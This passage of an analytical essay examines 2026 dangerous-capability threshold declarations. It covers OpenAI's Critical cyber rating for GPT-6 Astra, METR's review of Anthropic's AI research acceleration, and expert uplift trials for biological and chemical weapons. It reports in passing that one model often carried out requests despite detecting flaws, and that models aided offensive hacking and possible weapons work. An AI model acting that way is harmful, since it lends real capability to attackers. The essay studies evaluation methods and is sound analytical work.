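OpenAI had rated earlier models High because it could not rule that level out, and a sceptic can argue that it did something similar with Astra but used firmer language. The Critical threshold requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described two successful attacks using its experts' method, one on a browser and one on an operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and databases, but it records no success against fully hardened targets. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, and in the browser attack that the company describes, the testers had switched off one of the browser's main protections. After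 July, OpenAI also had more to lose by underrating a model than by overrating it.

Sceptics had already accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of Mythos Preview, pointing out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its release. The lack of a catastrophe is a fair reason to doubt predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and attackers need time to make use of a new tool.

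The difference between OpenAI's and Irregular's results may come partly from their testing methods. OpenAI gave Astra web access, many helpers and more than 40 hours for the browser, while Irregular cut the model off from the public internet. Weak elicitation had probably misled Irregular about an OpenAI model once before, in November 2025.

The December result is harder for the sceptics to dismiss. Zero Energy comes close to testing the other condition for Critical, which is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack given only the goal. AISI told the models what to obtain but gave no hints. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in earlier tests. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating.

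The range still fell short of a real attack in important ways. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it gave them no passwords. The network was smaller than a real company's, had one standard Windows protection switched off and had no security team watching it. Haigh cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI nevertheless thinks the models' true abilities are probably greater than it measured, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

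OpenAI therefore had positive evidence for its decision, even if it read the word "many" generously. If it declared the level early, it was probably not by much. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November and also rates as Critical, took a median of 15.4 hours to finish Zero Energy, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at about two-fifths of the cost. If OpenAI declared the level one model too soon, the crossing came about eleven weeks later, and the August warning gave a little over three months' notice instead of 25 days.

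## Was there notice before Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met?

OpenAI could point to working attacks when it declared that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. Anthropic had no such demonstration when it declared its AI research threshold met on 10 November 2026, because no single test can measure how fast a whole line of models is improving. Anthropic and METR, which it let in to check, both had to infer the pace from staff surveys, benchmark scores and internal records.

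Outsiders got some notice. In February Anthropic expected that models might soon cross an older threshold for research automation. In August it estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. On 2 November it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold, and it declared the threshold met eight days later.

### The staff survey

By February 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company surveyed 16 employees about the model. None expected it to become a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher within three months. Anthropic relied on this survey in its February Risk Report, where it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field.

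In May METR assessed that argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had shown it, and would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had come in since February, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

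METR criticised the survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. It also cited its own earlier finding that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

If 17 per cent of Anthropic's researchers expected a drop-in replacement, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in 20. A shared blind spot was probably a larger risk, since all 16 respondents worked for the same company and used the same model.

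METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers. A survey about replacement would give no warning of that. This turned out to be the more important gap. Anthropic's staff told METR in autumn interviews that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with little fully autonomous work. In May, METR had recommended that Anthropic use larger surveys with more detailed answers and report other evidence that would change earlier.

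The review came three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, too late for METR's criticism to affect the decision on that model. Anthropic had by then announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but the criticism could still improve the next assessment.

### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

In its next Risk Report, in August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products and that AI had made its research significantly faster, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company did not think AI had doubled the pace of its research, but it acknowledged that it was becoming less certain about the risks.

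Anthropic also wrote a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic described a speed-up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

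The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers could not tell from "not yet by a factor of 2" whether Anthropic was at 1.2 or 1.97, which is what someone who wants a warning needs to know. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

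Anthropic had been more cautious in 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. By that standard, an estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic admitted might be too low, would have been enough to act on. In August 2026 it relied on its central estimate instead.

METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. If Anthropic had published its private estimate in August, outsiders would have had nearly three months' notice that the threshold was close.

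Anthropic published its next two estimates in system cards. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and at about 1.7 in the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's private estimate in August was already close to 2, and 1.5 was a lower limit, so the apparent rise in the published figures may reflect an acceleration that the company had already seen in other data.

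### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's research from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

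METR had unusually deep access. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published.

METR published its conclusions on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown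 calls* quotes METR as saying that, by this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

METR also gave a broader judgement based on all the evidence it had seen. Most staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and there was disagreement within the team.

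METR explained that its November estimate was higher because it included new, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The increase therefore did not mean that the pace had jumped since Anthropic published the Haiku 5.5 card. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of the models by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

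| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August | Less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's private Risk Report, August | Just below 2 times; 1.97 on one leading indicator, by METR's calculation |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5, October | About 1.7 times |
| METR, benchmark index including unreleased models, November | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
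| METR, the same index with other developers' models added | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement, November | About 2 times (1.3 and 3 both possible) |

### How much of it was AI?

A doubled pace meets Anthropic's threshold only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it called this very uncertain. It thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains the reasoning in general terms. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but none of them can explain why it lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better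 AI systems, which then do the same.)

The 80 per cent figure matters because Anthropic's policy compares the new pace both with the fastest pace before AI contributed much and with the pace it would expect now without much AI help. If the index is growing at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the added 0.9, other causes account for 0.18, and the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the old rate. Double that is 2.36, so 1.9 would fall well short. If the true figure were 2.8, the top of METR's interval, the pace without AI would be 1.36 times the old rate and double that would be 2.72, so Anthropic would only just meet the condition.

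This is a rough calculation from a guess, but it suggests that the observed data alone did not clearly meet the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the public findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the new pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. On that comparison, 1.9 is close enough to 2 that the disagreement comes down to rounding and measurement error.

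Cotra also estimated how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so if algorithms account for the whole doubling in pace, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If their work and the experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the work, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the work. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster.

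Staff had been reporting figures of this size. In April, employees said Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In October, users of the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Anyone who believed these reports could have used Cotra's square-root rule to estimate the pace of progress. If algorithms and computing power contribute equally to progress, a fourfold gain in productivity implies a pace of 1.5 times the old one, a sixfold gain about 1.7 times, and a twelvefold gain about 2.2 times.

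These results are close to the estimates that Anthropic and METR published between September and November. The staff answers from April may therefore have given about seven months' warning, but the match could be a coincidence. The calculation doesn't account for easy improvements running out, and its results depend on the weights given to algorithms and computing power. METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought in informal Slack polls, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

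Experts outside Anthropic doubted the April figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a true fourfold gain would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having employees who worked without them but did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The post called this very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Even a warning that turned out to be roughly right would therefore have persuaded few people in April.

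### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that does this in the United States must file a prospectus, which describes the business and its risks, with the securities regulator. Anthropic changed what it told investors about AI research twice in 15 days. Zinner compared the three versions:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its rate of development until after it had happened.
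- On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. This version included the warning that Anthropic might imminently meet the threshold.
- On 10 November it declared the threshold met, and made clear that it was not relying "on what we have observed from current models". It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

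The change on 2 November is the most revealing for early warning. Anthropic had previously said that late detection could happen, and now it acknowledged that it had happened. It recognised at least one acceleration only in hindsight, even though it probably has the best data in the world on its own progress.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that this one model did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers. An investor who read only the card would have concluded that the threshold had not yet been met. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page as of 12 November, so readers had to connect the two documents themselves.

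Anthropic declared the threshold met before it had published the analysis behind the declaration. At the time of the filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and assessing the underlying data. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic said it planned to publish more soon on trends in acceleration. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that a report would follow "in the coming weeks", with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, its position under its policy, and new steps on safety and security.

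METR's findings, published five days before the change, are enough to explain it. Once its outside reviewer had estimated a doubled pace, Anthropic would have found it hard to keep telling investors that it might soon meet the threshold. The timing could also reflect other motives. A company can face lawsuits for leaving a known risk out of a prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers may have preferred to declare early. A claim that its AI is speeding up its own development might also attract some investors.

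### Why a faster pace shows up late

Zinner quotes Anthropic's statement in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Such indicators can trail behind a change of pace.

Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year on a capability index, or 1.25 points a month. If the pace doubles, the newest model moves another 1.25 points above the old trend each month. Individual models also land above or below any trend by chance, because some do better on the chosen benchmarks than others. If this scatter is typically 2.5 points, a model one or two points above the trend doesn't show that the pace has changed. The gap takes four months to reach 5 points, twice the scatter, and by then the company has made as much progress as it would have in eight months at the old pace.

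Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the pace rises by half, the gap grows by only 0.625 points a month and takes eight months to reach 5 points. It is even harder to tell which side of a threshold the company is on. Progress at twice the original pace and progress at 1.7 times that pace differ by 4.5 points a year, so they take more than 13 months to separate by 5 points. A developer could therefore know within a few months that its progress had accelerated, but still not know a year later whether the pace had doubled.

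These numbers are roughly realistic, though the size of the scatter is an assumption. The recent trend on METR's published chart is about 29 points a year, which at 1.9 times the old pace implies a baseline of about 15. Developers train several models a year, and fitting a line through all of them is more precise than judging the newest one alone. But METR had a full year of data, including models the public had never seen, and its interval for the 1.9 estimate still ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

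The illustration counts its four months from when the models begin to improve faster, but the research speeds up before that. Researchers need time to learn a new tool, and their discoveries help only once they have used them to train a model. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, the pseudonymous writer guesses that improvements to the first, longest stage of training take three to six months longer to appear than improvements to the later stages. With that delay added to the four months, a developer that relied on benchmarks alone would notice a doubled pace seven to ten months after its research had sped up.

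Finding the cause takes still more time. METR dates the faster trend from October 2025, but it thinks much of the acceleration in late 2025 had nothing to do with AI. A benchmark index cannot distinguish gains made through hiring from gains made through automation. Even if the faster trend had been obvious, Anthropic would therefore have needed interviews, staffing records and usage data to know in early 2026 whether the threshold was relevant.

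Outsiders are further behind because they see only the released models. Thezvi accepts that the public scores alone are also consistent with Mythos being a single leap and the rate of progress otherwise not changing, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The public could not have seen the unreleased models' scores before METR published them on 5 November, five days before the declaration.

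This delay is the best argument for letting expectations count. If Anthropic had waited until its observed pace was clearly above 2, it might have needed another year of data, during which its models would have made two years of progress at the old rate. Its August report suggests that leading indicators can arrive sooner. One implied 1.97 for July, while the benchmark index reached 1.9 only with models finished in the autumn. But one comparison between two different measures is weak evidence. A company that acts on leading indicators will also sometimes be wrong, and Anthropic thought its August estimate was probably too high.

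### What sceptics doubt

Outsiders cannot check most of the case for a doubled pace. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. It added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

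McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risk that METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods behind the speed-up, but a weaker one for hiding its size in particular areas. However, METR said that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing something.

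The visible evidence is sensitive to how it is analysed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent acceleration is Anthropic's scores catching up with its models' real abilities.

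METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its recent growth look faster by comparison. If the normal rate were 18 points a year instead of 15, the recent rate of 29 would be 1.6 times the normal rate, well short of a doubling.

dprkay replotted METR's chart in several ways. A one-off jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a trend about 1.6 times as steep as before, fitted the data quite well. Leaving out the Mythos models gave an even steeper trend than METR's, about 35 points a year. The writer's own conclusion was that the pace had probably doubled only recently and had been closer to 1.5 for much of 2026, but also that the pattern might be noise that happened to match what people expected. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted named hiring as a main factor or one of the two main factors, and extra staff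 would not count towards the threshold.

The index may also overstate progress. Its benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with answers that a computer can check, and models may improve faster on these than on the vague, open-ended work that makes up much of research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes this criticism of benchmarks in general, comparing them with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's time horizons had predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company had not published any in comparable detail, so his criticism raises doubts about Anthropic's pace but does not measure it.

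METR agrees that its index covers easily checked tasks and does not know how far its estimate applies to messier work. It also says it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further, more automation could speed research up again, and the index had sometimes understated how much models improved in practice. After METR's later tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

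The sceptics have a good case against the claim that Anthropic had demonstrably doubled its pace by October. Their case is weaker against the claim that progress had accelerated, because even dprkay's alternatives and METR's lower estimates are above 1. Their arguments bear less directly on the declaration itself, which Anthropic based on its expectations. To dispute the declaration, a sceptic would have to argue that the pace will not keep rising. METR saw no limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in the result. The public cannot judge this part of the case because of the redactions.

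### OpenAI's higher bar

OpenAI has made a similar claim about its own research without declaring a threshold reached. On 6 September 2026, in a post on research acceleration, it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards it. The intern is well short of the superhuman research agent in OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The threshold's other criterion, the fivefold speed-up, is also far above what METR found at Anthropic, so OpenAI could match that acceleration without reaching Critical. The intern would be a natural early warning for that level, but OpenAI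 set it as a research goal, and its Preparedness Framework does not list it among the thresholds that call for safeguards.

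## Can tests give notice of expert-level help with biological and chemical weapons?

By November 2026, developers had declared that models had reached a higher tier in cyber and in AI research, but none had done so for biological or chemical weapons. Between April and November, Anthropic judged that a series of strong models fell short of CB-2, its threshold for help with new weapons. In June it called the judgement "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. These judgements depend mostly on small groups of experts working on paper, which limits the warning they can give.

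### Why experts are harder to test than novices

Tests for the novice threshold concern weapons that already exist, so testers know what a right answer looks like. In the wet-lab trial, they could check whether a participant's cells had grown. Even Anthropic's February trial with PhD-level experts dealt with a known virus. For a new weapon, graders can only judge whether a design looks likely to work, because nobody can safely build it to find out. Anthropic acknowledged in its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that it could not validate the model's biological designs before launch.

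Qualified testers are also scarce. The ideal comparison group for CB-2 would be the world-leading specialists whom a model would have to replace. They have little time, and other experts must grade their work, so a developer can't repeat such a trial on every version of a model. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's September verdict, noted that the company relied heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 known to its reviewers dated from 28 May.

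It is also harder to define what counts as help for experts than for novices. Novices mostly fail on their own, so a trial can count how many succeed with a model. An expert team can already do much of the work, so a model helps by saving time or improving the odds of success, and measuring that requires an estimate of how the team would have done alone. The amount of help also depends on the user, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 helped more on scientific tasks when its user had more expertise.

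Small improvements at each step of a long project can add up to a lot. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected harm from an attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. If an attack has several steps, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. A hypothetical expert team with an 80 per cent chance at each of ten steps would have about an 11 per cent chance of completing all ten (0.8^10). If a model raised the chance at each step to 88 per cent, the chance of completing all ten would rise to about 28 per cent (0.88^10). A trial would need about 325 attempts in each group to reliably detect the difference between 80 and 88 per cent at one step. The expert exercises that Anthropic ran in June and November had between 10 and 16 participants each.

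The same arithmetic can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the team has no chance at one of the ten steps and the model doesn't help there, the overall chance of success stays at zero however much the model helps with the other nine. Anterola and colleagues gave an illustrative calculation for cyber, but concluded that the evidence on biology was too limited to support any numerical threshold.

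### Anthropic's verdicts in 2026

| Date | Model | Verdict on CB-2 | Evidence or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Not crossed | A clearer case than its successor, by Anthropic's later account |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Not crossed, but "near the border" | Expert panels, two uplift trials, a planning exercise and two computational tasks |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Not crossed | Roughly as capable as Mythos 5 |
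| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" | Trials with people and automated tests |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not crossed | Graders thought the work done with it would otherwise have taken 8.4 working days |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed | Two exercises with 16 participants each; 15 working days by the same kind of estimate |

Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards on biology and cyber, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

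Anthropic explained its June verdict in the most detail. It had specialists, including a team from the consultancy Deloitte, question Mythos 5 about every stage of developing a weapon. They described it as the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. They also found that it preferred complicated designs to simple ones and began with optimistic plans that they repeatedly forced it to revise. The outside team found that it often detected a flaw in a request but carried the request out anyway.

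Anthropic also ran two trials to measure uplift. In the first, five teams of three planned a catastrophic scenario. Each team had a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. All five chose the same broad type of agent, so the trial provides less evidence about originality than five independent answers would. In the second trial, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but three people are too few to show how well chemists do without the model. Even if all three had failed at some step, the true success rate for people like them could plausibly be as high as 60 per cent.

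The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from a defensive planning exercise. Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts. Independent graders ranked two of the three teams without a specialist above all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. They estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5.

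Anthropic thought this suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to show much. If specialist knowledge made no difference, two non-specialist teams would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). If specialist teams still beat non-specialist ones two times in three, a simple ranking model puts the chance of that result at about one in 12. The result is therefore less than two and a half times as likely with no specialist advantage as with a substantial one. Every team also used the model, so the exercise could not show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

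Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, mainly because it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and tended to accept its user's framing even when the plan was flawed. The company also gave less weight to strong results on short tests, since AI models usually do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks. It thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class specialist in a few areas, but CB-2 requires this across the whole process, from the design of a weapon to its use. Even so, Anthropic expected the model to speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new weapons and to "materially increase their chances of success".

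Anthropic expected better prompting and better software around the model to reduce two of the faults that the reviewers had found: invented citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions. It did not predict the same for weak ideas and poor judgement, which mattered more to the verdict.

Because of the near miss, Anthropic released Fable 5 with new filters that pass questions about frontier biology research to a weaker model. Anthropic maintained that Fable 5 was below the threshold, so the filters went further than the precautions at the lower tier. It admitted that a determined and sophisticated state would still have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights. In August it cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic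 loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In September it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the system card's results from two November exercises, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth elements. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report in the exercise so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants and graders could both be right, because the participants judged how much the model had helped them and the graders judged whether the result would work.

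Estimates of time saved can't yet be compared across different exercises. Graders put the work done with Mythos 5 in June at 72.5 working days, and the work done with its stronger successor in November at 15. The estimate fell because Anthropic had set a different task. Only results from the same exercise, such as the rise from 8.4 to 15 days, can show a trend. Thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but asked what higher number would have changed the verdict. He also doubted that this method would give advance notice of someone overcoming the models' remaining failings.

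### A narrower threshold

Anthropic reworded CB-2 shortly before the June verdict. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In August Anthropic reported that its models might give the relevant actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold.

Under the old wording alone, this comes close to a statement that the models had reached the threshold, as does Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as likely to improve an expert team's chances of success. If that wording had stayed in place, biology might well have been the first higher tier that any developer declared reached, almost three months before OpenAI's declaration about Astra.

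There is a good case for the new wording. Almost any useful research tool significantly helps an expert, so a good literature-search program might meet a threshold based on help. Replacing a rare specialist, by contrast, would remove what Anthropic sees as the main barrier to new weapons. But thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries about looking only at that path, although he accepts it as a reasonable main scenario. A model could make an existing expert team much faster and more reliable without replacing anyone on it, and the new wording would not cover this.

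Anthropic could have kept "significantly help" as an early-warning alert one step below CB-2, since a model that helps experts a great deal would naturally come before one that replaces them. The filters on Fable 5 show that the company saw a need for something between its two thresholds, but it has not written that step into its policy.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Critical level for biology is closer to Anthropic's old wording than to its new one, because a model can reach it by enabling an expert to develop a new threat, without replacing a specialist. OpenAI has declared the Critical level reached for cyber but not for biology. How it would classify a model like Mythos 5 depends on what "enable" means. If the model has to make possible something the expert could not do alone, speeding up the expert's work is not enough. If it only has to make success much more likely, Mythos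 5 as Anthropic describes it would be a strong candidate.

Google has no counterpart to CB-2, so a Gemini model could give a well-funded expert team a great deal of help without reaching the company's one critical level for these weapons. Google's alerts warn only of that level, so they don't cover this case.

### Do the novice tests give any warning?

Models have largely saturated the written tests for the novice threshold, and there is a strong argument that these tests now give no notice of the expert threshold. A model can help novices by passing on knowledge that experts already have, but an expert team may instead need a new idea or a colleague with a rare skill. Testing what a model knows about existing pathogens therefore gives a developer little evidence of whether it could supply either.

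Anthropic's June results support this premise. Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent on the virology troubleshooting test, compared with 57 per cent for Mythos Preview, which is two months older. On one of two longer virology tasks, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.77, which Anthropic attributed to shorter answers that skipped steps the marking scheme rewarded. These two novice tests showed no progress, although over the same period Anthropic saw significant gains in its chemical and biological evaluations as a whole, and its CB-2 verdict went from fairly clear to doubtful.

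The argument also depends on whether models can help novices before they can help experts. Helping experts may be easier, because an expert catches the model's mistakes and brings the laboratory skill that the novices in the wet-lab trial lacked. If models become very useful to experts first, a developer that waits for a novice trial to show uplift could miss the higher threshold.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, that assessments may create a false sense of security if they rely on novices being held back by a lack of hands-on skill. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The trial, published seven weeks later, is evidence against their view, at least for models from mid-2025. If Brent and McKelvey are right, novices are closer to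 a dangerous level of capability than the trial suggests, and the two tiers may arrive in the expected order. Their argument matters less for expert teams, which already have the practical skill.

Some scientists have already turned to AI for work of this kind. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic announced it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. None of its biological cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, so these scientists were using models that Anthropic considered less capable. The cases show that experts want such help, but they are poor evidence of how much the models helped.

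While scores on the novice tests were low, they were evidence against danger at both the novice tier and the higher tier, because a model that can't answer questions about known viruses is unlikely to design a new one.

### Ordinary biology research as a stand-in

Gains in legitimate biology research may give developers a better warning, because designing a new medicine takes many of the same skills as designing a new weapon. Tracking these gains would remove most of the obstacles to testing experts. Unpublished laboratory data can serve as an answer key, many more qualified people are available for comparison, and researchers can safely make a harmless design to see whether it works.

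Anthropic already uses two computational tasks of this kind, which it ran with Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives a set of RNA sequences with a measured score for each, predicts the scores of other sequences, and then designs new ones to score as highly as possible. Dyno gave the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Across eight attempts, Mythos 5's average was above the 75th percentile of these people for design and above the 90th for prediction, and one attempt beat the best human design. The model improved on most measures when Anthropic gave it more time and eight scored reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, which suggests that it can learn from previous results as a research team does.

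This task is the closest thing to an early-warning test for the expert tier, and Anthropic describes it as an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". However, Anthropic found that the task's two original scores no longer separated the newest models well, so it began to report two more.

The other task stopped working as a threshold sooner. Models have to predict which variants of a harmless virus, widely used in gene therapy, will assemble properly. Anthropic set the threshold at the score of an existing protein model used without any refinement, and every Claude model it tested from Sonnet 4.6 onwards has beaten it. There is no human score to use instead. But when Anthropic offered the models extra training data that could mislead them, earlier models did worse with it, while Mythos 5's performance held steady. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement. In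 the same month, Anthropic's reviewers criticised the model's judgement on open-ended plans, so skill on a task with a definite answer may not carry over.

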